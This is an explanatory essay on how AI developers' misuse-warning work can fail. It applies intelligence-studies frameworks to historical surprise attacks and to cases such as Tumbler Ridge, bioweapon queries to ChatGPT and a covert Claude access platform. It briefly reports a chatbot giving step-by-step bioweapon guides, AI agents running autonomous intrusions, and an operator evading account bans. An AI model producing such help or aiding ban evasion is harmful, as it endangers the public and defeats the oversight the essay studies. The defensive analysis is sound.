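# Avoiding warning failures in AI misuse threat intelligence

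## What does AI misuse threat intelligence do, and what counts as a warning failure?

AI misuse threat intelligence is the work of finding people who use AI models to do harm, working out what they are doing, and explaining it to someone who can act. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) all employ teams for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with cases from seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). The actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions, and individuals with a political cause.

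Companies have rules and filters for the kinds of abuse they already know about. Misuse that nobody has described yet is harder to deal with. Somebody has to notice it, believe it is real, and get a decision about it while it is still small. A warning failure occurs when harm happens because one of those steps was missed.

### From a lead to a ban to a better filter

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* describes the routine work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share.

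Leads come from Anthropic's own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners, and open (public) sources. A typical detection tool is a classifier, a model that sorts text or activity into categories fixed in advance, so it has no category for a new kind of misuse. A tip from a partner can reveal activity the classifier misses.

Investigators then review the activity to understand what the actor was doing and how. They look for misuse patterns, which are recurring ways of using the model for harm that show up across several conversations or accounts. The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the activity, which Anthropic attempts only "where the evidence allows". Attribution has become harder. Technical sophistication used to be a fair clue to whether the actor was a state service or a lone criminal, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that it no longer is, because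 single operators now run campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

The company disrupts an operation by banning the accounts involved. It strengthens its defences by using what the investigators learned to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. For example, Anthropic analysed as a set 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and updated Claude's built-in classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and the team's own investigations. The last step is to share findings, where relevant, with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public.

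This list omits a step between understanding a new method and changing a classifier or a policy. Someone has to decide that the change is worth making, and that person may well be outside the threat intelligence team. Much of what can go wrong with warning goes wrong at this step.

OpenAI's version of the work is broadly similar. For covert influence operations (attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives the sequence "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose". The more telling difference is in how OpenAI divides the labour, and the best evidence for that is its job advertisements. According to *Abuse Investigator*, investigators on its Intelligence and Investigations team look especially for new types of abuse, so that partner teams can write policies and build safeguards that work at scale. The same team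 includes a Strategic Intelligence and Analysis unit, which monitors and forecasts. In *Quantitative Intelligence Analyst*, OpenAI sought someone for that unit who could find risks "before they are well-defined, measurable, or widely understood" and build "upstream early-warning" frameworks to inform downstream detection. On paper, then, OpenAI has made warning a separate job, though advertisements are much weaker evidence of what a company has than of what it wants.

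Google's Threat Intelligence Group draws on a wider range of sources: activity in Gemini, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. It can therefore catch misuse of models that Google doesn't run. The May 2026 edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes criminals who were planning to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a mass scale. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped the criminals find and weaponise the flaw, but did not believe that the model was Gemini. The February 2026 edition explains that when misuse does involve Gemini, Google disables the accounts and passes the findings to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which uses them to strengthen both the classifiers and the model itself.

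Each of these teams sees only part of the threat activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that this activity rarely stays on one platform and doesn't always stay with one AI model, and that an operator may use different models at different points in the work. An apparently minor oddity in one company's logs could be one stage of a larger operation.

### Enforcement and warning

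Enforcement removes known abuse by deciding whether a particular account falls under an existing rule and category. Warning involves recognising a new pattern and getting a decision about it. A warning is a judgment that harm may be coming, delivered to someone who can act on it.

A team can be good at enforcement and hopeless at warning. Suppose that a company bans forty accounts for fraud in one month and is right every time. Suppose also that thirty of the forty had handed the entire job of deceiving victims to an AI agent, in a way nobody had seen before, and that no one ever laid the thirty cases side by side. Enforcement worked forty times and warning didn't happen at all. The next month's fraudsters will find the method just as open to them. (The bans weren't wasted, though. They are exactly the raw material that a warning analyst needs, which is presumably why Anthropic counts its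 enforcement team among its sources of leads.)

Nikki Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) follows the usual distinction between strategic and tactical warning. Strategic warning concerns the emergence of an important threat that calls for action to deter or defend against it. In model misuse, an example would be "lone operators are beginning to run intrusions that used to need a team, so our cyber safeguards rest on an outdated assumption." Tactical warning concerns the timing, method, perpetrators and targets of an imminent threat, such as "this group is about to use this flaw against the users of that product." Google's discovery of the planned mass exploitation provided mostly tactical warning, giving the software's makers something specific to fix.

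Analysts also borrow the terms "signal" and "noise" from older trades. A signal is information that points to a real threat, such as a dozen apparently unrelated accounts giving a model the same unusual set of instructions. Noise is the irrelevant or misleading material around it, such as questions about break-ins from security professionals, students and novelists who have honest reasons for asking. Telling them apart is unusually hard here because malicious actors, like everybody else, most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. In the February edition, the group's analysts also described malicious software that contained a fixed request to Gemini. They judged that the request would probably not strike anyone as malicious without the software around it. The signal was in the context, so someone reading one conversation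 at a time would not have found it.

A base rate is how common something is in the whole population. If ten accounts in every million run a certain scam, the base rate is 0.001%. Published case studies don't help estimate base rates. Anthropic, for example, chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and novel, and warned readers that they aren't typical. A false positive is a harmless case that a detector flags, such as a hospital pharmacist asking about lethal doses. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the detector flags. At a rate of 1%, a detector looking for those ten scammers would also flag about ten thousand innocent accounts per million.

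### Three places where warning can fail

Ikani's main contribution is to divide warning into three dimensions, which she calls analytical, process and political, each with its own characteristic failure. This helps locate what went wrong after a disaster, when people tend to say that "the warning failed" as though warning were a single act.

Analysts may misunderstand the threat. At an AI developer, investigators might see the accounts but classify them as ordinary spam, or explain a new threat by its similarity to an old one. Ikani counts this as a failure of analysis but is fairly forgiving about it, because surprises depart from the status quo and the data seldom point to one outcome.

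A warning can also fail because it doesn't reach the right person. An analyst may understand the pattern and write it up, but the memo goes to the fraud team when someone else is responsible for the classifier that needs changing. Ikani quotes Cynthia Grabo, a veteran of American warning intelligence, as saying that a warning which exists "only in the mind of the analyst is useless". A warning passes through many people on its way up a hierarchy, and any of them can stop, soften or delay it.

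A warning can also fail because the person who receives it does not act. Ikani gives political reasons for this: competing interests, careerism, a bias towards the status quo, and the fact that warnings may be wrong while action is costly. In a company, the head of a product may understand a warning and still postpone the fix because it would inconvenience paying customers or delay a launch.

In this last category, Ikani requires decision-makers to take the warning seriously and then prioritize or dismiss it on its substance, even if that isn't what the analysts want. A product head who reads the evidence, finds it thin and says so has made a decision. It is a failure when decision-makers let the warning lapse or reject it for reasons unrelated to whether it's true. A developer would do well to keep this distinction.

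Ikani also argues that success is a matter of degree, and grades each dimension on a five-point scale from full success to complete failure. Separate grades help identify what to fix. If detection was excellent but a manager failed to act on the result, buying better detection tools would not solve the problem. When Ikani applied the scheme to three historical surprises, the process dimension scored worst in two of them and the political dimension in the third.

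The dimensions also conflict with each other. Sending warnings faster leaves less time to check them. Analysts who want to persuade a busy executive may simplify their findings until they are no longer quite accurate. And people listen less to an analyst who raises too many false alarms, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect.

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a warning worked. Ikani classes the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success within the US government, although the invasion went ahead. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm afterwards, because somebody acted on it and nothing happened. Google's analysts wrote only that their discovery "may have prevented" the planned mass exploitation. A warning failure therefore requires both harm and a break at one of the three places, and a year without harm doesn't prove that the chain is sound.

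Ikani built the scheme from the study of governments and international bodies, and illustrated it with 23 public records from three cases. The scheme was not designed for a company whose analysts and decision-makers may work on the same floor. The division into understanding, delivery and action seems general enough to apply to such a company, but the relative frequency of the three failures may be different there.

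### What "before it scales" means in numbers

Threat intelligence teams want to catch new misuse "before it scales", but they need to specify what to measure. The four measures are the number of accounts involved, the number of victims, the number of separate actors copying the method, and the time to detection.

Accounts are the easiest thing to count, since the developer has the logs, but the count is also the most likely to mislead, because one account can be used for many attacks. In one criminal operation in Anthropic's 2026 report, an attacker used a single stolen access key for an AI service for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Counting accounts would have recorded this as one account, which belonged to a victim.

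Victims are closer to what people care about, but the developer mostly can't see them, and a single intrusion can produce many. In the same set of cases, one breach of a software provider gave the attackers data from about 200 of its customers. For influence operations, it isn't clear who the victims are, and OpenAI instead uses the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign has spread on a scale from 1 to 6. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) placed a campaign of Chinese origin in Category One, which means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading beyond it. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, as Dark Reading reported in *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), so by this measure OpenAI caught all of them while they were small.

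The number of actors copying a method is probably the best guide to whether a pattern is scaling, rather than a single operation growing. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a way of organising largely autonomous cyber attacks that one suspected state-sponsored group had used. By September 2026, Anthropic found that the method had spread to every class of actor it investigated, including lone individuals. Counting the actors who copy a method requires telling them apart, so attribution is useful even when nobody expects an arrest.

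Time to detection is the interval between when a misuse pattern first occurs and when the team recognizes it. How short it needs to be depends on what the team hopes to prevent. An individual attack may move too fast for a memo to help. In a campaign that Google's investigators traced in 2026, AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. But a method takes months to spread from one actor to many, so a warning in the third week is still very useful.

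Time to detection has two weaknesses. Its starting point is provisional, because investigators may later find an earlier case, which would make last year's performance look worse. It also stops at recognition, so it captures only failures of understanding. A team could spot a new pattern in two days, wait four months for a decision, and still report an excellent time to detection. To expose the other two kinds of failure, the team would also have to record the date the warning reached someone with authority to act and the date that person decided.

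With those dates, analysts can check "before it scales" by counting the accounts, known victims and actors on the day of the decision. The threshold depends on the harm. A new style of spam might still count as early with fifty accounts and three imitators, but for help with a biological weapon, even one victim or a second actor is too many.

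## Why have intelligence services and online platforms been surprised?

Governments have studied their own warning failures for more than eighty years, and they keep finding that somebody already had the information. But where it got stuck varies, so a team that copies the remedy for one surprise may still be vulnerable to the next.

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 is the founding case in the study of warning failures, largely because of Roberta Wohlstetter's book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington expected war. On 27 November they sent their Pacific commanders an explicit war warning that predicted an aggressive Japanese move within days and named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets.

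The officials left out Hawaii because they thought its inclusion was obvious and an attack there was improbable. The officers in Hawaii concluded that Washington shared their view that they faced only minor threats. Hawaii was the only outpost that failed to set an appropriate level of alert.

Wohlstetter described the problem as one of signals and noise. In 1941, the signals pointing to Hawaii were mixed in with many messages pointing elsewhere, so they were less obvious than they look when a book lists them one after another. Most also had several plausible explanations, and analysts chose the one that fit what they already expected. Collecting more information might not have helped, because it would also have brought in more noise.

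On this account the analysts misunderstood the threat. But the message of 27 November also failed in delivery, and in a way that is easy to overlook. It arrived on time, at the right desk, and its readers took it to mean roughly the reverse of what its writers intended. The last warnings came on the morning of the attack, when, as Ikani points out, the army and navy may no longer have had time to do anything effective. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz calls this the point of diminishing returns: defences take time to mobilise, so after a certain date even a perfect warning is worth little. (At an AI developer, the delay would include the time it takes to retrain and test a classifier.)

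### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Israeli analysts had watched both armies gather, but they believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the concept". Egypt still lacked the aircraft, so the analysts explained the troops as an exercise. Because the theory was about aircraft, tanks at the Suez Canal could not count as evidence against it, however many there were. The theory had once been a fair account of Egyptian thinking, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had since decided on a limited war that didn't require those weapons.

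The American political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), attributed the failure largely to this habit of disregarding warning signs that contradicted finished assessments. Relying too heavily on raw reports can also contribute to failure, as it did in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when American decision-makers concentrated on the latest raw data at the expense of refined analysis.

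There had also been a false alarm in May 1973, when the Israeli command rated an attack as more likely than it did in October, and no attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, then had less credibility when he challenged the intelligence officers. According to Betts, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and in October he could not persuade his colleagues when the worry was justified.

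Israel's leaders received some warning before the war but hesitated to act on it. Ikani notes that mobilising the reserves would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. So the political part of the warning chain also failed, but the misunderstanding came first and made the hesitation look reasonable.

An AI developer's version of the concept might be the belief that nobody runs an operation this large without a state behind them, which was reasonable until lone operators began running them. Analysts who hold such a belief should at least write down what evidence would prove it wrong and check that they are watching for it.

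### 11 September 2001

Before al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the relevant knowledge was spread across several places. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew early in 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, held an American visa, but its officers did not get him onto a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but the managers it was addressed to did not see it until after the attacks.

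Besides these failures of delivery, there was a political failure at a higher level. The country's leaders had centred their security policy on defence against ballistic missiles and, according to Ikani, were not receptive to warnings about terrorism by non-state groups. Even if the Phoenix memo had been routed better, it might therefore have reached people who didn't want it.

### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

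About 5,500 attackers entered Israel from Gaza on the morning of October 7, 2023, and the attack killed more than 1,200 people. Israel already had the plan for the attack, which its intelligence officers called "Jericho Wall".

Published accounts differ on when Israel learned of Hamas's battle plan. Michigan Public (2025), reporting on an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, said that Israel knew of the plan as early as 2018. The army's inquiries, as summarised by the news agency JNS, found that military intelligence obtained it in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. After an eleven-day war in May 2021, the army believed that it had deterred Hamas. Analysts took Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, for a pragmatist mainly interested in rockets, according to Israel365 News. The army has since concluded that Hamas decided in April 2022 to launch a large attack and was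 85% ready by that September.

So this was a failure of understanding centred on a fixed belief, much as in 1973. The intelligence was also delivered badly. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reported that some senior officers reviewed the plan in the year before the war without knowing that its core dated back to 2018. A new plan might be a wish list, but an enemy that has spent five years improving a plan probably means to use it. People familiar with the discussions told Ynetnews that commanders who knew the plan's age might have asked for more troops on the border.

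Ynetnews reported that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of "Jericho Wall" two weeks after the war began, although he had previously run both military intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza. A sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had understood the danger and emailed senior intelligence officers about it. The sergeant wrote that the scheme, which had been practised, was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American research institute.

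A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It concluded that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS. All Israel News reports that the panel also described a "black hole" from August 2022 until the attack, during which nobody monitored the plan continuously. Officers had read and assessed the document, but afterwards no one had the job of checking whether their assessment still held.

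Much less has come out about the politicians. The army and Shin Bet investigated themselves, but no independent commission has yet questioned the ministers, which is partly why blame has so far fallen on analysts and officers. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over who should appoint the commission. The president of the Supreme Court chooses the members of a state commission, but Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister at the time of the attack, wanted the coalition and opposition to choose them. On 25 November 2026, a new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a state commission, but the bill still needs three more readings (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026).

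### Facebook and "Stop the Steal"

The nearest corporate precedent is Facebook's handling of the movement that formed around the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 US election. Its supporters joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An internal Facebook task force reviewed what had gone wrong, and BuzzFeed News published its full review in April 2021.

The first "Stop the Steal" group appeared on election night. Facebook's staff noticed it almost at once because its comments contained so much hate and incitement. They removed it two days later, after it had gained more than 300,000 members in a single day. Copies appeared, and staff dealt with those one by one too.

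The task force blamed this way of working: "we were looking at each entity individually, rather than as a cohesive movement". Staff could remove a group only when it crossed a threshold, and they could not act on most individual posts and comments because these broke no rule. The pattern was visible only when the groups were viewed together. According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89% of all its civic groups. Just 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 88 of the 137 heaviest inviters also ran other Stop the Steal groups.

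The task force found other causes besides judging groups one at a time. Facebook treated "Stop the Steal" and "Storm the Capitol" as separate designations, so staff couldn't add up a group's offences across the two. Its policies on coordination concentrated on fake accounts, but most of these organisers were real people using their own names. The task force wrote that the company had little policy on "coordinated authentic harm". Facebook had also been preparing for a repeat of the previous surprise. NPR (2021) reported that the company's worst-case scenarios had been foreign interference and hacking, and that it took comfort from avoiding them while this movement was growing.

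Accounts differ on whether there was also a political failure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Facebook rolled back as many as 22 emergency measures after the election. Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed internal documents, said the motive was growth. Facebook said the situation was more nuanced and described the task force's review as the work of one team among many.

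The task force acknowledged that the situation had looked unclear. Four-fifths of the people who sent invitations had invited fewer than ten others, which is how any popular cause spreads, and staff could not easily tell a coordinated campaign from frightened voters exercising free speech. Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher then at Harvard, was less forgiving and told BuzzFeed News that everybody had known something like it was coming.

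Facebook did better with the next movement. When some of the same people began promoting a "Patriot Party", staff recognised the connection, restricted its groups and limited its most active recruiters. Facebook stopped the term "before mass adoption", according to a memo quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*. That may be true, though the party might have failed anyway. Facebook had also quietly hindered a new political party, on evidence that white nationalists and militia members were promoting it. Looking at whole networks catches harm that case-by-case judgments miss, but it also affects people who have individually done nothing wrong.

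### Are such failures inevitable?

Betts thought intelligence failures were inevitable, in the sense that no reorganisation could abolish them, and he gave three reasons. First, evidence is ambiguous, so the same facts will support more than one explanation. Second, judgment is ambivalent. A careful analyst often ends up undecided between two views, and a busy leader can then adopt whichever is convenient. Third, reforms atrophy. The safeguards people set up after a disaster lose their staff, standing or purpose as the years pass without another one.

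The usual remedies do not escape this, in Betts's view, because each causes trouble of its own. Planning for the worst case every time is expensive and leads people to stop listening. Having several advocates argue before a leader takes up time that leaders don't have, and leaves a non-expert to referee between experts. (Betts had been a junior member of the National Security Council staff, and recalled never having time to read all the relevant analyses even there.)

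After Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the 1973 war, Israelis proposed reforms including a central evaluation unit and more independence for civilian intelligence. Betts listed an existing or former American counterpart for each reform, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. The comparison is imperfect because Israel had far more reason to watch the Egyptian army, but it is still hard to believe that Israel was surprised because it lacked these arrangements.

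Israel's surprise in 2023 fits the part about decay. Israel had spent decades studying its surprise of 1973 and had kept a devil's advocate unit in military intelligence. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) nevertheless finds the old patterns before the Hamas attack: groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and more confidence in technology than in understanding the other side's culture. According to the Center for Israel Education (2025), three of the army's main findings about 2023 matched those of the Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 war.

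Betts also claimed that major failures of attack warning come mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts missing the relevant data, and that leaders often dismiss correct warnings. The cases above support only half of this. Analysts had detected relevant data in all of them, but in 1973 and 2023 it was largely intelligence officers who disbelieved it, and in 2023 the head of the army hadn't heard of the plan at all. Betts's claim holds up fairly well if "leaders" includes the heads of intelligence services, but the evidence is much more mixed if it means only the politicians at the top.

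### Three cases, graded separately

Ikani's own case studies help here, because she grades analysis, process and politics separately for each.

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the UK | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
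| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 (warning in the EU) | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

British officials had expected an influenza pandemic for years before COVID-19. A leaked 2018 risk assessment scored the impact of pandemic flu at five out of five, and that of newly identified infectious diseases at only three. The plans therefore suited an illness that was contagious for less time than COVID-19, was spread less by people without symptoms, and could be treated with existing antiviral drugs. Exercises in 2016 had already shown that preparations were inadequate and that agencies needed to share information better. When COVID-19 arrived, agencies still had no protocols for doing so, and ministers worried about the economy and how the public would react to a lockdown.

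The American case was almost the reverse, because the analysts did about as well as they could have. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and had access to a security camera in its corridor. In 2015 the Dutch told the Americans, who correctly worked out that the group had entered the computers of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party. An FBI agent then called the committee's switchboard and reached a general help desk. On a later call, an employee took down the warning but doubted that the caller was from the FBI, and so wrote only a mild memo. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016. WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the committee's emails the following month.

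AI developers should find that story worrying, since they too will sometimes have to warn an organisation that has never heard of them.

European officials received warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. The European Union's delegation in Moscow mentioned the risk in October 2013, its consulate in Crimea reported troop movements early in 2014, and the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly told their colleagues that Russia would go further. Other officials discounted them as "Russia hawks", and several countries had energy ties with Russia that they did not want to disturb. Most international relations scholars did not expect the intervention either, with only 14% of the 905 polled on its eve thinking it likely.

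Ikani drew on eight public records for the British case, nine for the American and six for the European. She chose well-documented cases, graded them herself, and intended them to illustrate the scheme, not to be compared with each other. They are therefore not evidence that process fails twice as often as politics.

### When warning worked

Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* argues that even the best systems "will have big failures" and recommends small reforms over grand ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007). Because Betts never claimed that every warning fails, a few successes don't refute him, but they can show what was different when warning worked.

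Six months after Pearl Harbor, American naval codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway, another Pacific base. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had aircraft carriers waiting. The evidence was more specific than in 1941, and the recipient was ready to act on it. (It helps to have had a Pearl Harbor recently.)

The American warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 is more instructive, because it persuaded the Biden administration but not the governments in Paris and Berlin. American analysts described the coming invasion in great detail, and Washington warned both governments persistently. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a difficult journey home overland.

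The French and Germans had reasons to distrust American intelligence. Ikani points to the fall of Kabul, which had surprised the Americans only months earlier, and above all to Iraq. A French insider recalled that colleagues thought American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". This suggests that whether people believe a warning depends partly on whether the sender's earlier warnings were accurate, sometimes including those from twenty years before.

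### Iraq and the opposite error

In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Leaders accepted this warning, but it was wrong. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, they found no stockpiles of these weapons.

Some of the mistakes were the same ones people make when they miss an attack. Analysts looked for evidence that fitted their belief, and didn't notice how much of it fitted other explanations equally well. They argued sharply over details, such as whether some imported aluminium tubes were for nuclear work, but nobody offered a general alternative explanation for Saddam Hussein's behaviour.

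The estimate's presentation made the problem worse. A reviewer of Betts's book in The American Interest (2007), who had managed such estimates, observed that the managers of this one had removed the hedging language, so it sounded much too certain for the evidence. In Britain, officials who read intelligence assessments thought "likely" and "probable" conveyed different levels of confidence, but the writers had been using them interchangeably for style.

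The same reviewer argued that each day on which United Nations inspectors found nothing ought to have weakened the belief. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that an analyst begins 90% sure that the weapons exist, and that if they do exist, each inspection has one chance in ten of finding them. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour, and every empty inspection multiplies them by 0.9. After twenty empty inspections the analyst should be about 52% sure, and after forty, about 12%. (This treats the inspections as independent. If Iraq had been moving the weapons ahead of the inspectors, the fall should be slower, but there should still be a fall.)

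A misuse investigator who is convinced that criminals are using a new method can make the same error, taking each clean account as proof of how well the criminals are hiding. Innocent customers then lose their accounts, and executives are less likely to believe the next warning.

### What the failure studies leave out

Nearly all of this knowledge comes from post-mortems of disasters. Ephraim Kam's *Surprise Attack: The Victim's Perspective*, one of the standard works, studies victims, so it begins with cases in which the attack happened. Successful warnings attract less attention and often remain classified.

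A list of warning signs drawn only from post-mortems of surprise attacks can mislead analysts, because nobody writes post-mortems on weeks when nothing happened. Suppose historians examine twenty surprise attacks spread over fifty years and find unusual radio traffic in the week before every one. If one week in ten has unusual traffic, those fifty years contain about 260 such weeks, and only twenty of them came before an attack. An analyst who raised the alarm each time would have been wrong twelve times out of thirteen.

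After a disaster, it is also easy to see which signals were about it, as Wohlstetter pointed out about Pearl Harbor. The Israeli sergeant's email looks prophetic now. There is no published count of the equally urgent but mistaken emails that others in Israeli intelligence wrote about Hezbollah, Iran or the West Bank, so it's difficult to say how much weight a sensible superior should have given this one.

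The supposed false alarm of May 1973 may have been correct, because Israel's preparations may have persuaded Egypt to wait. If so, Elazar lost influence for a correct judgment.

Betts repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and heard predictions of war from the "worriers and fretters" every year. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." Assuming one prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars. A warning team that reports only how often it was right could match his record by never warning. To avoid being misled by its own accuracy rate, a developer can log every internal warning on the day someone raises it, including those that come to nothing, and also record the harms that nobody warned about.

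## Where has warning about AI misuse broken down so far?

AI developers do not publish logs of that kind, so anyone studying their warning failures has to rely on a letter that one company wrote to a government, press reports about what its staff knew, and the case studies that threat intelligence teams publish about operations they stopped. These sources reveal several breakdowns, but they don't show how common each kind is.

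### Tumbler Ridge

Canadian police said 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, then died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company had banned a shooting suspect's account without referring it to the police. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to make a referral. OpenAI did not make one because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months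 before attack* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that the user's conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed whether to tell the police.

The detector worked, and the case reached people who could have called the police. As far as outsiders can tell, they considered it on its merits, so by Ikani's standard this was not a political failure, however terrible the result. OpenAI had misunderstood the threat and built that mistake into its rule. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Like the Israeli "concept" of 1973, the old rule required one kind of evidence when the available evidence was of another kind.

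The grade for delivery depends on where the chain ends. If it ends with the reviewers at OpenAI, delivery succeeded. If it ends with somebody who could have stopped a shooting, nothing was delivered at all. A ban was the strongest step OpenAI could take by itself, and it did nothing about the danger outside ChatGPT. (It should also have ended OpenAI's view of what this person was typing, which is a cost of banning that people seldom mention.)

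The ban didn't end the suspect's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but its staff discovered a second account only after the suspect's name became public. They then gave that account to the police. This was an ordinary failure of detection. The letter doesn't disclose when the second account was opened or what it contained.

OpenAI may also have failed to recheck old cases as its referral criteria changed. O'Leary says in the letter that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The work had therefore started before the shooting, although O'Leary doesn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect in time, the account already met them and OpenAI hadn't made the connection. O'Leary mentions no review of earlier bans. Whenever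 a developer lowers a threshold, it could reread the cases that fell just short of the old one, which should be fairly few. Israeli officers made a similar omission with the "Jericho Wall" plan after first assessing it.

It is much harder to say that the original decision was unreasonable. OpenAI has not published how many accounts it banned for violent content that summer, or how many of those its staff considered referring to the police. Referring five accounts would have been easy, but referring five thousand would have given the police a long list of mostly harmless people that included one future killer. We also don't know what the police would have done if they had received the killer's name.

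### Poison and bioweapon queries

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says more generally that it acts when it detects someone potentially planning violence,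 and that this can include revoking access.

A few hundred people is about one in a million of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Many of them were presumably curious, joking, or testing the filters, and referring them all might have made the few who were serious harder to spot. But it would be surprising if none of them warranted a referral, and the published summaries don't describe how OpenAI's staff told the worrying ones from the rest.

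Besides referral, OpenAI could have given strategic warning without naming anybody. CybersecAsia reports that queries about toxins and pathogens surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. That surge is worth reporting to a government even if every individual behind it is harmless, since it suggests that people have noticed the model's new abilities.

Separately, OpenAI had an internal warning about GPT-5. According to The Decoder's summary, the company rated the model high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

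If that account is right, the employees understood the problem and reported it to people with authority, so any failure was in the decision. But blocking health researchers is a real drawback, and OpenAI may have had test results that justified the lower rating. Ikani's question is whether the executives weighed the employees' findings or disregarded them, and answering it would require the internal record of why the rating changed.

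Anthropic handled one biological case differently. In May 2026, its classifier for biological misuse blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Although the classifier blocked every related exchange, Anthropic's staff still investigated, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. By the end of the month, Anthropic had banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and had shared its findings with governments and the other affected AI companies.

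The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Understanding, delivery and decision had all worked quickly, but the bans didn't keep the operator out, and better warning wouldn't have fixed that.

### How autonomous hacking spread

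Developers recognised autonomous hacking early and told the public about it, and it spread anyway.

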